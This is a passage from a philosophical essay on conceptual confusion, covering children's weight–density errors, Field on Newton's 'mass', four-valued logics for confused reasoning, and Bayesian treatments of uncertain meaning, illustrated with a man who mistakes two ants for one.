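An uncertain child might also give contradictory answers. A girl who understands both weight and density (heaviness for size), but isn't sure which of them makes a block steel, might go by weight for some blocks and by density for others. Smith and colleagues looked for signs of two concepts, such as a generalization that used only one of the ideas, and found none in the children they classed as conflating. However, they did not ask the children how sure they were, which would have helped to distinguish conflation from uncertainty.

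Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden (2010), in *Situated Naïve Physics*, doubt that any stable concept explains the errors. They asked 58 children and 21 adults whether cubes would sink or float, which neither weight nor size alone could predict. People judged the same cubes correctly 75% of the time when they saw them one by one and 66% of the time when they saw them in pairs that made differences in weight or size stand out. Adults did worse with pairs too. Kloos and colleagues conclude that the errors arise from the person and the task together, so it is pointless to ask which task reveals what a child really knows.

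The adults' results show that this kind of error alone can't establish a conflation, since many adults understand density. But Smith and colleagues also expected the task to matter, because a child with one concept will use whichever part of it the situation brings to mind. A second experiment by Kloos and colleagues is more of a problem for Smith and colleagues. Ten children aged 4 and 5, who saw the cubes only one at a time, answered correctly about 70% of the time. If children of this age consistently use density to predict floating and weight to predict whether a bridge will collapse, then they have two concepts by Smith and colleagues' standard.

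But there were only ten children, and only five did better than chance over the whole session. They may also have felt the difference without having a concept of density. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, so density already affects how heavy things seem. diSessa (2002) asks how we would know a concept if we saw one, and argues that researchers need to distinguish several kinds of mental entity. This matters here because a child could have a feel for floating that she never connects with the difference between steel and aluminium.

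Another sign of conflation is that people don't look for the measurement that would settle the matter. A child who knows that density is at issue should compare blocks of the same size. Smith and colleagues let children check a block against the ones they had already sorted, but the children did so only occasionally. TERC's *Inferring material composition from weight and size* followed children from grade 3 to grade 5, some of whom received special teaching. When they had to work out what a cylinder was made of, the taught children increasingly stacked small cylinders to match the size of a larger one before comparing weights. This fits the idea that they were learning to separate density from weight, but it is weaker evidence than contradictory answers, because a person may understand two diseases well and still not know which test tells them apart.

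We might also expect confused people to stay confident while contradicting themselves. Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, asked 575 adults where a ball would land if it dropped from the ceiling of a steadily moving train, along with three similar questions. It lands directly below, but many people think it falls behind. The participants then answered four questions about forces on their own bodies, such as whether the Earth's rotation would push them backwards, before answering the original questions again. Their average score on the original questions rose from 2.32 out of 4 to 3.29, which means many of them held inconsistent views.

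People who only went through the three rounds did not improve on the original questions, and their confidence hardly changed. People did improve if Bascandziev told them to think about how their answers were related, or if they read an explicit statement of what followed from the second set. The gains were small, but they support Kuhn's idea that a thought experiment can change people's minds without new data. They don't show that the participants had conflated two concepts, because a person can have separate beliefs that conflict and never have compared them.

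### Newton's mass

A concept can conflate two things without producing any of these signs. Newton and his successors used the concept of mass successfully for two centuries, without obvious contradictions. But in the 1973 paper *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, the philosopher Hartry Field argued that relativity had revealed two quantities that Newton had treated as one.

The first is rest mass, which is the same for every observer. The second is relativistic mass, which depends on the body's speed relative to the observer and equals m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is the rest mass, v is that speed and c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by only about five parts in a billion.

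| Newtonian claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| Mass is the same for all observers | True | False |

Field denies that Newton meant one rather than the other, because nothing about Newton's use of the word favours either. Each quantity makes one of these central claims true and the other false, and Newton's measurements fitted both quantities equally well. Physicists today usually reserve "mass" for rest mass, but that later convention doesn't settle what Newton was talking about.

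Field concludes that Newton's word "mass" "partially denoted" both quantities. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. For example, Newton was right that it takes more force to give a more massive body the same acceleration from the same starting speed, because this holds on both readings. But his claim that momentum is mass times velocity is neither true nor false. If Field is right, a historian who spreads her credence between the two readings wrongly treats Newton's meaning as unknown, because there is no further fact about it for her to discover.

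## By what logic should a confused person's reasoning be judged?

Logicians usually call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is unclear how this applies to reasoning with a confused concept. If Field is right, Newton's claim that momentum is mass times velocity is neither true nor false, yet physicists reasoned from it very successfully. A different logic for confused thought would also bring different rules for credences, because what the probability axioms allow depends on which sentences entail which.

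### Validity without truth

Suppose Fred watched Ant A eat a grape and later watched Ant B eat a raisin, and neither ant ate anything else. He reasons that Charley ate a grape, that Charley ate a raisin, and therefore that Charley ate a grape and a raisin. Frost-Arnold and Beebe discuss this example in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*. If "Charley" refers to whichever ant Fred was watching, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so Fred has equivocated. But this seems a harsh verdict on an argument with a valid form.

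Camp holds that Fred's thoughts about Charley are neither true nor false, although his reasoning can still be valid or invalid. MacFarlane reconstructs the argument as follows. The usual ways of giving Fred's sentences truth values make some of his arguments invalid or weak, but charity requires us to count those arguments as good. So we should not give the sentences truth values at all, not even "Charley is an ant". MacFarlane is inclined to accept the conclusion, but thinks the premise about charity needs much more defence than the two pages it gets.

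Ordinary speakers seem to disagree with Camp about truth. Frost-Arnold and Beebe told 214 undergraduates about Fred and asked whether various sentences about Charley were true, false, both or neither. The students generally treated "Charley" as a name that can refer to one or more things. This is evidence about how people talk, but it doesn't settle which of Fred's arguments are good.

We could also keep the classical definition of validity. Fred's argument would then be valid because, whichever single thing "Charley" names, his conclusion is true if his premises are. Camp objects that a standard of validity must be authoritative, meaning that the reasoner has grounds to care about meeting it. As MacFarlane explains, Fred would care about the classical standard only because he doesn't know that "Charley" fails to name a single thing. People who conflate two things on purpose, as Camp thinks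 Locke did with mental acts and mental objects, don't have this reason to care about it.

### Sam and Sal

Camp's own standard uses the advice of two imaginary authorities, Sam and Sal. Sam takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and Sal takes it to mean Ant B. After a thorough investigation, each of them answers Yes or No, or gives no answer, to every atomic sentence, which is a simple sentence without "and", "or" or "not". Their answers combine into one of four values:

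- **Yes** if at least one authority says Yes and neither says No.
- **No** if at least one says No and neither says Yes.
- **Neither** if both give no answer.
- **Both** if one says Yes and the other says No.

A sentence with the value "both" has a Yes and a No. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a Yes whenever all its premises have one, and lacks a No whenever all its premises lack one. Camp thinks Fred should care about this standard because it preserves the experts' good advice.

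For compound sentences, Camp uses the tables of Belnap–Dunn logic, a four-valued system from the 1970s. One of its inventors, Nuel Belnap, was thinking about how a computer should answer questions when its data bank contains contradictions. "Not A" has a Yes if A has a No, and a No if A has a Yes. "A and B" has a Yes if both A and B have a Yes, and a No if either has a No.

| A | not A | A and B, if B is Yes | if B is No | if B is both | if B is neither |
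| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | both | neither |
| No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| both | both | both | No | both | No |
| neither | neither | neither | No | No | neither |

In classical logic, a contradiction entails everything, but in this logic it doesn't. "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley did not eat a grape" each have the value "both", but "Charley is an elephant" has the value "No", so it does not follow from them.

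If the authorities always agree and always answer, only Yes and No occur, and the tables are classical. This may be why some confused words do little harm. Frost-Arnold, in *Free Logic*, gives the example of "warm-blooded", which conflates getting energy mainly from food, having a fast metabolism and keeping a roughly constant temperature. Three authorities could each take the word to mean a different one of these properties, but they would often agree, because many animals have all three or none.

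### An anomaly

MacFarlane found a problem with the table for "and", and Fred's argument about the grape and the raisin illustrates it.

| Sentence | Sam (Ant A) | Sal (Ant B) | Value by the tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charley ate a grape | Yes | No | both |
| Charley ate a raisin | No | Yes | both |
| Charley ate a grape and a raisin | No | No | both |

Sam and Sal would each reject the last sentence if asked, so its value ought to be No. Camp noticed this discrepancy and accepted it. MacFarlane thinks the problem is more serious than Camp realized, because Fred was meant to care about the values as a record of expert advice, and in this case that record is wrong.

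Changing the table would not help. If Ant A was hungry yesterday and Ant B was not, "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley was hungry" each have the value "both", but now Sam accepts their conjunction and Sal rejects it, so the conjunction should have the value "both" too. The inputs are the same as in the case of the grape and the raisin, so no table can give "both" here and No there. Also, if the conjunction about the grape and the raisin had the value No, Fred's argument would be invalid, since each premise has a Yes and the conclusion would not. Camp can count the argument as valid only by giving its conclusion a Yes that neither authority would give.

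Judging by the tables is also less charitable than Camp wanted. Disjunctive syllogism is the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Let A be "Charley ate a grape" and B be "Charley ate a beetle". "A or B" has a Yes because Sam accepts A, and "not A" has a Yes because Sal rejects A. B has no Yes because it is false of both ants, so the inference is invalid.

Disjunctive syllogism is risky for Fred, who may get one premise from each ant, but that risk doesn't by itself justify this result. He runs the same risk when he joins two sentences with "and", which the tables allow.

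### Truth from a perspective

The simplest repair is to record which authority said what, so that a Yes from Sam and a No from Sal is a different value from the reverse. Camp rejects this because he thinks the values should carry no information that distinguishes the two ants. MacFarlane sees no good reason for this restriction, but he admits the repaired system would be ugly. With four authorities and three possible responses from each, it would need 81 values.

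MacFarlane prefers an idea that Camp mentions and quickly drops: a confused belief can be true from one perspective and false from another. "Charley" refers to Ant A from one perspective and to Ant B from the other. Neither perspective is the correct one, so Fred's beliefs are still not simply true or false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true from every perspective from which all its premises are true.

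This removes the anomaly. "Charley ate a grape and a raisin" is false from both perspectives, as it should be. Fred's argument for it is still valid, because its premises are never both true from the same perspective. Every other classically valid argument, including disjunctive syllogism, is also valid, since "Charley" names exactly one ant from each perspective.

The definition considers the perspectives one at a time, which *A new kind of semantics for confusion* calls a "local" test. A "global" test requires only that the conclusion be true on every reading if the premises are true on every reading. Given what the ants ate, the step from "Charley ate a grape" to "Charley ate a raisin" passes the global test because its premise isn't true on both readings, but it fails the local test because its premise is true and its conclusion false when "Charley" is read as Ant A.

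MacFarlane leaves open whether Fred has any reason to care about validity in this sense. That depends on what it means for a claim to be true from a perspective, and on what makes someone occupy a perspective. He suggests, very tentatively, that a theory of what people commit themselves to when they assert something could explain both.

Such a logic may also tell us nothing about Fred. *A new kind of semantics for confusion* quotes the philosopher Krista Lawlor, who objects to assessing Fred's beliefs by checking them against each ant. Fred thinks there is one big ant, and we are the ones who list two. Lawlor says that when we assess him this way, we "give up on understanding the confused belief" and use Fred as a badly calibrated instrument for detecting the facts. The same objection applies to MacFarlane's two perspectives. They work better than Camp's tables for judging Fred's arguments,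 but they don't describe how he thinks.

### Lewis on equivocation

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) looks for a logic that is safe to use with ambiguous sentences. Each such sentence has one of three values: true on all its readings, false on all of them, or true on some and false on others. Lewis doubts that ambiguity could motivate exactly four values, because if a reading could also lack a truth value, there would be seven possible combinations.

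He allows mixed readings, in which a word changes its meaning partway through a sentence. In "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", the first "bank" probably means a riverbank and the second probably means a financial institution. "Charley ate a grape and Charley ate a raisin" likewise has a true reading if the first "Charley" refers to Ant A and the second to Ant B. Mixed readings are one way to make sense of Camp's extra Yes. Sam and Sal would not give it, but someone who switched from Sam's interpretation to Sal's mid-sentence would.

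Lewis describes two logics for this purpose. One preserves truth on at least one reading, and the other also preserves truth on all readings. Disjunctive syllogism fails in both. He recommends them to a "pessimist" who thinks ambiguity is everywhere and we can't always remove it. Classical logic is safe if every word keeps one meaning throughout an argument, but the pessimist can't tell whether any such reading makes all her premises true.

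The pessimist uses a weaker logic because she distrusts her words. Fred has no such doubts, so he will readily use disjunctive syllogism. We should use classical logic to predict what he will infer, and treat "Charley" as an ordinary name.

Fred also differs from people with inconsistent beliefs. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three together, because his beliefs were in separate fragments that he used on different occasions. When beliefs are fragmented like this, even the inference from A and B to "A and B" can fail. Lewis had failed to combine beliefs about the same things, whereas Fred combines beliefs about different ants.

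### Credences that sum to more than 1

Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, develop a theory of credence from Belnap–Dunn logic. They replace possible worlds with states in which a sentence can be true only, false only, both (a "glut") or neither (a "gap"). Each state has an ordinary probability. The credence in A, written p(A), is the total probability of the states in which A is true, including those in which it is also false. These credences obey three axioms:

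- 0 ≤ p(A) ≤ 1.
- If A entails B in Belnap–Dunn logic, then p(A) ≤ p(B).
- p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

The three axioms are much weaker than the usual ones. A person with a credence of 0.5 in every sentence, including every contradiction, obeys them all.

Suppose now that Sam and Sal are uncertain. Sam has credence 0.9 that Charley has eaten today and 0.1 that he hasn't, while Sal has credences of 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging their credences would give 0.55 and 0.45, which hides how much they differ. Klein and colleagues also define a "credulous" rule, which takes the higher credence in each sentence. It gives 0.9 to "Charley has eaten" and 0.8 to "Charley has not eaten", for a total of 1.7. The rule resembles Camp's, where a single Yes is enough to give a sentence a Yes. It assigns these probabilities to the four kinds of state:

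| "Charley has eaten" is | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| true only | 0.2 |
| false only | 0.1 |
| both | 0.7 |
| neither | 0 |

The glut counts towards both credences, so they are 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. In general, the credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1 plus the probability of a glut minus the probability of a gap. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents such pairs as points in a square, with one coordinate for the support for a sentence and one for the support against it. Ordinary credences lie on the diagonal where the coordinates sum to 1. Sam and Sal's combined pair, (0.9, 0.8), is close to (1, 1), the corner of complete conflict.

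MacFarlane's anomaly has a counterpart here. Suppose Sam is certain that Charley has eaten and Sal is certain that he hasn't. Both give credence 0 to the contradiction "Charley has eaten and has not eaten". If we combine their credences by taking the higher one for "Charley has eaten", "Charley has not eaten" and the contradiction, we get 1, 1 and 0. The third axiom then requires a credence of 2 in "Charley has eaten or has not eaten", which is impossible. Klein and colleagues avoid this by letting the combined credence in the contradiction rise to 1, even though Sam and Sal both give it 0.

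Klein and colleagues intend gluts to represent conflicting information, such as contradictory reports from two sources that a person considers reliable. If Sam and Sal were witnesses describing the same ant, the 0.7 would measure a real conflict between them. But they are describing different ants and could both be right. The numbers are the same in either case, so we can't tell from them whether anyone has confused two things.

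The numbers aren't Fred's credences, either. He has never heard of Sam and Sal, and his credences that Charley has eaten and that Charley hasn't may both be 0.5, with no glut. Someone who knows exactly which ant she is asking about but has heard contradictory reports is more likely to have a glut. Klein and colleagues give rules for updating on new evidence, but these only change the probabilities of states and don't turn credences about Charley into credences about Ant A and Ant B. The theory doesn't yet predict bets, because Klein and colleagues leave its decision theory for future work.

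### Confusing gambles

*Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) presents another theory, which starts from gambles. A gamble is a gain or loss that depends on an unknown outcome. Accepting a gamble commits a person to taking the gain or loss, and rejecting it means that she considers accepting it unreasonable. A gamble is "unresolved" if she does neither and "confusing" if she does both. Belnap–Dunn logic has the same four combinations, but in this theory an axiom called No Confusion rules out confusing gambles.

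The axiom follows from what rejection means. To reject a gamble is to consider it unreasonable to accept, so nobody should accept a gamble she rejects. Quaeghebeur and colleagues recommend investigating the source of any confusion, but they also show that we can remove it mechanically by withdrawing the acceptance, the rejection or both.

A person can break this axiom without any conceptual confusion, for example by accepting a bet on rain in the morning, forgetting about it, and rejecting the same bet in the afternoon. Fred can obey the axiom despite his confusion. He accepts a bet that Charley ate both a grape and a raisin, and never thinks of rejecting it. His confusion conflicts with a more basic assumption of the theory, that exactly one outcome on a list will occur. Fred would list "Charley has eaten" and "Charley has not eaten", but if only one of the two ants has eaten, neither outcome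 describes what happened.

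## Can confusion be treated as uncertainty about what one's words mean?

Camp's and MacFarlane's logics give Fred no credences of his own. A Bayesian would rather treat a word's meaning as a fact about the world, which a person can be uncertain about like any other. If all confusion were like this, we would only need a longer list of possibilities, not a new logic or a new kind of credence.

### Worlds paired with interpretations

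An interpretation assigns referents and meanings to someone's words. Suppose an agent spreads her credence over pairs of a possible world and an interpretation. A sentence is true at a pair if what it means on that interpretation is true in that world. Her credence in the sentence is the total credence she gives to the pairs at which it is true. The sentence is either true or false at every pair, so the usual probability axioms still apply.

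For example, a Dutch friend writes to a guest in English that the last train leaves before half eight. In British English "half eight" means 8.30, but its literal Dutch translation means 7.30. The guest gives credence 0.7 to the British meaning and 0.3 to the Dutch one. She also vaguely remembers the timetable, and gives credence 0.5 each to the train leaving at 7.15 and at 8.00.

| Train leaves at | "Half eight" means | Credence | Is the sentence true? |
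| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.15 | 8.30 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 7.15 | 7.30 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 8.00 | 8.30 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 8.00 | 7.30 | 0.15 | No |

Her credence in the sentence is 0.85. If she trusts her friend about trains, she rules out the last row and divides the other credences by 0.85. Her credence in the 7.15 departure rises from 0.5 to 0.59 and her credence in the British meaning from 0.7 to 0.82, so she learns about both the timetable and her friend's English from the same message.

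We could also treat the language people speak as part of each possible world. The linguist Lassiter assumes that people in each world speak exactly one perfectly precise language. Two of these languages might differ only in whether one word applies to one object. Lassiter explains vagueness using a probability distribution over such languages, an idea that goes back to David Lewis. Lassiter adds that assuming one language per world simplifies the model but isn't necessary.

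This approach handles some cases that look like confusion. A student who trusts her physics teacher can be nearly certain that "the entropy of an isolated system never decreases" is true while having very little idea what entropy is. Her credence in the sentence is high but spread over many interpretations of "entropy", some of which she rules out as she reads more.

### The diagonal proposition

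In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker looks back on a method he developed in the 1970s for representing two ways the truth of a remark depends on the facts. The facts determine both what the speaker said and whether it is true. Yablo's lecture handout *Assertion* (2011) quotes an example from Stalnaker's original paper. A speaker tells O'Leary, "You are a fool." O'Leary is a fool but doesn't think so. Daniels, who is standing nearby and is not a fool, thinks the speaker was talking to him. Both men think the remark was false, O'Leary because he disagrees about the facts and Daniels because he has misunderstood what was said.

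The method has four steps:

1. List the relevant worlds. World i is the actual one. In world j, which is how O'Leary sees things, the speaker was talking to O'Leary but the fool is Daniels. In world k, which is how Daniels sees things, O'Leary is the fool but the speaker was talking to Daniels.
2. Work out what the remark means in each world. In i and j it means that O'Leary is a fool, and in k it means that Daniels is.
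3. For each of these meanings, fill in a row showing the worlds in which it is true.
4. Read down the diagonal, from top left to bottom right.

| World in which the speaker makes the remark | True of i? | True of j? | True of k? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i | **True** | False | True |
| j | True | **False** | True |
| k | False | True | **False** |

The diagonal proposition is, roughly, that whatever the speaker said is true. It is true in i and false in j and k. Suppose a bystander who could not see whom the speaker was facing gives i, j and k credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her credence that O'Leary is a fool is 0.7, because he is one in i and k, but her credence in the diagonal proposition is 0.5.

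The method also helps with necessary truths that seem informative. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to the same thing in every possible world, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in all of them and must have credence 1. Yet O'Leary might not know that it is true. Stalnaker describes a world that fits what O'Leary does know, in which one body appears in the evening, a different one appears in the morning, and people call them "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". The sentence expresses a necessary truth in our world and a necessary falsehood in that one. Its diagonal proposition is therefore true in our world and false in the other, so O'Leary can give it a credence of, for example, 0.3 and raise it when Daniels tells him that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

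Separatory confusion, mistaking one thing for two, fits this treatment well. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Pierre is in London and says in French that London is pretty but the city he is in is not. Jacques tells him that this city is London. Until then, Pierre had high credence in worlds where the city he calls "Londres" is somewhere else. Such worlds are possible, so an ordinary credence function can represent his mistake and its correction.

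People can also be certain of the wrong interpretation. A policeman stops a driver whose licence requires him to wear glasses. The driver says, "I've got contacts," and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. The policeman has no doubt about what the driver meant, but because he knows what contact lenses are, a brief explanation would move his credence to the right interpretation.

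Fred's confusion is harder to treat this way. The diagonal proposition of "Ant A is Ant B" is true in any world where the two names refer to the same ant, but Fred doesn't use those names. He can use descriptions instead while he remembers the sightings. Once he forgets them, he has only the name "Charley", and unlike the policeman, he has no correct reading to switch to.

### Meaning as a hidden variable

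A more recent defence of the Bayesian approach comes from an online exchange between Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, who both research theories of agency. Ngo imagines a friend who says "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". We could ask whether this includes futures in which genetic engineering has turned our descendants into another species, everybody has uploaded their mind to a computer, or everybody is frozen and awaiting revival. Ngo argues that if the friend has never considered these futures, there is no fact about whether the sentence covers them. He takes this as a reason to allow degrees of truth.

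Wentworth instead gives the listener a hidden variable, S, for what the sentence means. The listener never observes S directly but infers it from the friend's words, the rest of the conversation and anything the friend says about her intentions. For example, a listener might have credence 0.1 that everybody will be dead in 100 years, 0.05 that everybody will be an upload, and 0.4 that the friend's "extinct" includes uploads. If the sentence could be true only in those two futures, and the listener treats S as independent of what will happen, the listener's credence in the sentence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.12.

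Wentworth also allows S to remain uncertain after the listener has learned every physical fact about her friend, or even about the whole world. He compares it to temperature in the standard model of an ideal gas, where temperature is a hidden variable T. Given T, each particle's velocity in any direction follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance proportional to T. An agent who starts with a reasonable spread of credence over temperatures and then learns every velocity will put almost all her credence near the temperature that matches the average energy. The remaining spread, as a fraction of the temperature, is roughly √(2/n), where n is the number of velocity components. For 1,000 particles moving in three dimensions, n is 3,000 and the spread is about 2.6%. With more particles it becomes tiny, but never zero. The particles are the whole world in this model, so the agent has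 nothing left to learn that would reduce the spread.

This is possible because the variables in an agent's model don't have to correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth points out that one could program a Bayesian reasoner to believe it lives in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and then feed it data from a webcam. It could keep updating even though its variables matched nothing in front of the camera.

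The gas example shows that permanent uncertainty causes no mathematical problem, but T is useful for a reason that may not apply to S. An agent who has measured half of the particles can use T to predict the rest. S can help a listener predict what her friend will say about uploads. But Ngo observes that people sometimes obviously did or didn't mean to include a case, sometimes don't know, and sometimes give an answer that depends on how one presents the case. Suppose the listener knows that her friend would say yes to one description of uploading and no to another. She can now predict both answers, and it is unclear what purpose her remaining credence of 0.4 serves.

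S also belongs to the listener's model, which may not be a model of the speaker. A listener may wonder whether the friend meant to include uploads, but the friend is not uncertain about this, since she has never thought about them.

### Fred and his cousin

Suppose Fred's cousin knows that there are two big ants, Ant A and Ant B, in his colony. She has heard him talk about Charley and assumes he gave the name to one of them, but she doesn't know which, so she gives each interpretation a credence of 0.5. She has credence 0.8 that Ant A is healthy and 0.8 that Ant B is, and treats the two claims as independent. Her credence that Charley is healthy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Fred thinks there is only one big ant, and his credence that Charley is healthy is also 0.8.

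They decide to check by turning the ants on their backs. A healthy ant rights itself 90% of the time and a sick one 10% of the time. Errors in different trials are independent. Fred and his cousin watch the same trials, but only she can tell the ants apart.

| Trials so far | Fred: Charley is healthy | Cousin: Ant A is healthy | Cousin: Ant B is healthy | Cousin: Charley is healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
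| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ant A succeeds | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Ant A succeeds, Ant B fails | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Ant A succeeds 10 times, Ant B fails 10 times | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Fred's odds that Charley is healthy start at 4 to 1. A success multiplies them by 9 and a failure divides them by 9, so one success and one failure cancel out. His cousin doesn't cancel them, because the success and the failure are evidence about different ants. By the last row she is practically certain that Ant A is healthy and Ant B is sick, and is uncertain only about which of them "Charley" names.

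Fred may find the last row strange, because on his model the chance that one ant succeeds exactly ten times in twenty is about six in a million. But he could easily decide that the test is no good.

They also respond differently to evidence about the name. Suppose that after the first two trials they learn that Fred was looking at Ant A when he chose the name, and his cousin takes this to settle what he meant. Her credence that Charley is healthy rises from 0.64 to 0.97. Fred already thought he had been looking at Charley, so he has nothing to update.

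If the ants' health is independent, we cannot match both rows by representing Fred as uncertain between the two interpretations, whatever fixed weights we give them. To match his credence of 0.97 after the first trial, we would have to put all the weight on Ant A. Ant B's failure would then make no difference, but Fred's credence falls back to 0.80.

We could get Fred's credences by supposing that he thinks the two ants are always healthy or sick together. But we would also have to suppose that he thinks they match in whether they have eaten, where they are, and everything else he believes about Charley. This no longer resembles uncertainty about a word. It would be simpler to say that he is thinking about worlds with one big ant.

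### Worlds with one ant

Krista Lawlor, who objected to judging Fred's beliefs by checking them against each ant, defends a more sympathetic way of interpreting him in *A notional worlds approach to confusion* (2007). In the abstract, she rejects the pessimistic view that we must depart far from normal interpretation to understand confused belief, and argues that we can treat confused statements much as we treat empty names.

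Frost-Arnold and Beebe give "Vulcan" as an example of an empty name. It was meant for a planet between Mercury and the Sun that would have explained some discrepancies in the observations. There is no such planet, but we can understand an astronomer who thought Vulcan was probably small by considering worlds in which there is one. A person's notional world is the world as she takes it to be.

Lawlor's question is about meaning, but the idea extends to credences. We can model Fred's credences using worlds that each contain exactly one big ant, which is healthy in some worlds and sick in others. His credences over these worlds can obey all the axioms, and conditionalization produces the numbers in his column of the table. The model also predicts that he will conclude, without making a logical error, that a single ant both drank and carried a crumb. The problem is that the single big ant in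 his worlds corresponds to two ants in the real world.

This is a much better model of Fred's reasoning than uncertainty about interpretations. The actual world is missing from his list, but that alone doesn't make him confused. It is also missing from the list of the neighbour who has only ever seen one of Fred's two big ants, and the neighbour isn't confused. The two men differ in where their information comes from, and a credence function doesn't represent that.

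The case is further complicated if Fred gives a credence of 0.01 to having two big ants. We can then ask how confident he is that Charley is healthy, given that there are two. If one is healthy and the other is sick, it isn't obvious what would make "Charley is healthy" true. So Fred needs to interpret his own word "Charley" after all, at least in those worlds.

### Interpretations nobody has considered

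Fred can't spread credence over two meanings of "Charley" that have never occurred to him, but he might still suspect that something is wrong with the word. In an example from Unnsteinsson, someone who thinks "bank" refers only to financial institutions hears a friend say "Meet me at the bank", meaning a riverbank. The hearer may falsely believe that her friend's concept of a bank is the same as hers. She could also doubt this without having thought of riverbanks. Similarly, Fred could reserve a credence of 0.02 for the possibility that "Charley" has some defect he hasn't thought of.

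That would make him more open-minded, but he still wouldn't know how to update. To apply Bayes' theorem, he needs to know how probable ten successes and ten failures are if "Charley" has an unknown defect, and that hypothesis is too vague for him to work this out. He also can't work out which of his beliefs about Charley he should keep if the hypothesis turns out to be true. The person waiting at the wrong bank can phone her friend, who already has the other meaning in mind, but Fred needs someone to supply the two ideas or has to come up with them himself.

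A Bayesian could reply that an ideal agent would have included every interpretation from the start. That may be right, but that agent would begin in the cousin's position. Fred begins with one idea, and a description of him has to allow for that.

### The need for a clear language

The cousin's calculation uses the names "Ant A" and "Ant B", which only someone who can distinguish the ants could have introduced. Such people exist in Fred's case. But when the Florentine experimenters wrote about "degree of heat", perhaps nobody could have stated the two interpretations, temperature and amount of heat. Newton's contemporaries could not have divided their credence between rest mass and relativistic mass either. In such cases, we can describe confusion as uncertainty between interpretations only after somebody has drawn the distinction.

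We can describe people in terms they don't understand, just as a biologist can use equations to describe how a bat finds its prey. But a credence is supposed to be the agent's own degree of belief. If a historian gives credence 0.6 to the hypothesis that "degree of heat" means temperature on a certain page, this describes her uncertainty about the Florentines, and it does not follow that they were uncertain about it.

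Another reply is that people's thoughts may be clear even when their words aren't. A participant in the exchange between Ngo and Wentworth compares ambiguous sentences to messages that people send over a channel while reasoning privately in an unambiguous language. This fits the guest who wonders about the train, because she has clear ideas of 7.30 and 8.30 and only her friend's message is unclear. But people also seem to think in imprecise concepts, such as baldness, so a speaker may have no more precise thought that would settle what she meant. Fred's problem is certainly in his thoughts and not just in his words.

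We could try to avoid the problem by assigning credences only to observations, but this would leave out the reason for Fred's mistakes. Suppose Ant A usually stays on the left of the colony and Ant B on the right. Someone could learn that ants on the left tend to turn themselves upright and ants on the right don't, without using "Charley", "Ant A" or "Ant B". This would be a good way to predict the next trial. Fred doesn't predict it that way, because he treats every trial as evidence about a single ant, which he calls "Charley".

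### When no interpretation is correct

Suppose Fred has seen each ant equally often and was looking at neither when he chose the name. His cousin learns this and every other fact about how he uses the name. She still has no reason to favour Ant A over Ant B, so her credence in each interpretation remains 0.5. If each world contains exactly one precise language, then she doesn't know which language Fred speaks. But there seems to be nothing left for her to discover, as with Newton's "mass" on Field's account.

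The diagonal proposition faces the same problem. Stalnaker explains that we have to derive the diagonal from what a sentence means in each world. To fill in the row for the actual world, we need to know what "Charley is healthy" means here. If it doesn't express any one proposition, we can't complete the row, and the diagonal has a gap at the actual world.

There may be a fact about what Fred is referring to in some of his remarks. Frost-Arnold and Beebe discuss the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that different uses of a word can have different referents, depending on what led the speaker to produce them. If Fred says "Charley is eating" while staring at Ant A, he is plausibly talking about Ant A, and the students in their survey tended to think he could say something true about it this way. We could therefore assign a referent to each use of the name separately. But Kitcher accepts that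 some uses may be indeterminate. A likely example is Fred's saying "Charley is strong" a month later, with no particular sighting in mind.

We could also drop the assumption that only one language is correct in each world, as Lassiter allows, and give the interpretations weights. The weights might measure how well each interpretation fits Fred's use of the name. But we would need a further argument that anyone should bet according to these weights, since a measure of fit isn't obviously a degree of belief.

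Wentworth would answer that the cousin can keep her credence of 0.5 even if no physical fact could settle the matter. The arithmetic still works, but this answer leaves out a practical difference. After the first two trials, a ticket that pays $1 if Charley is healthy is worth 64 cents to her. If there is a fact about which ant Fred means, learning it before she decides whether to buy the ticket at that price is worth about 17 cents to her. Half the time she will learn that he means Ant A, which makes the ticket worth 97 cents, and she will gain 33 cents on average by buying it. Otherwise she will learn that he means Ant B, and won't buy it.

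If there is no such fact, she should not pay to look for it. She should instead ask the bookmaker how the bet will be settled if one ant is healthy and the other is sick. Similarly, someone betting with Ngo's friend about extinction would need to agree beforehand on who wins if everybody has become an upload.

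## Does it help to assign credence to something finer than possible worlds?

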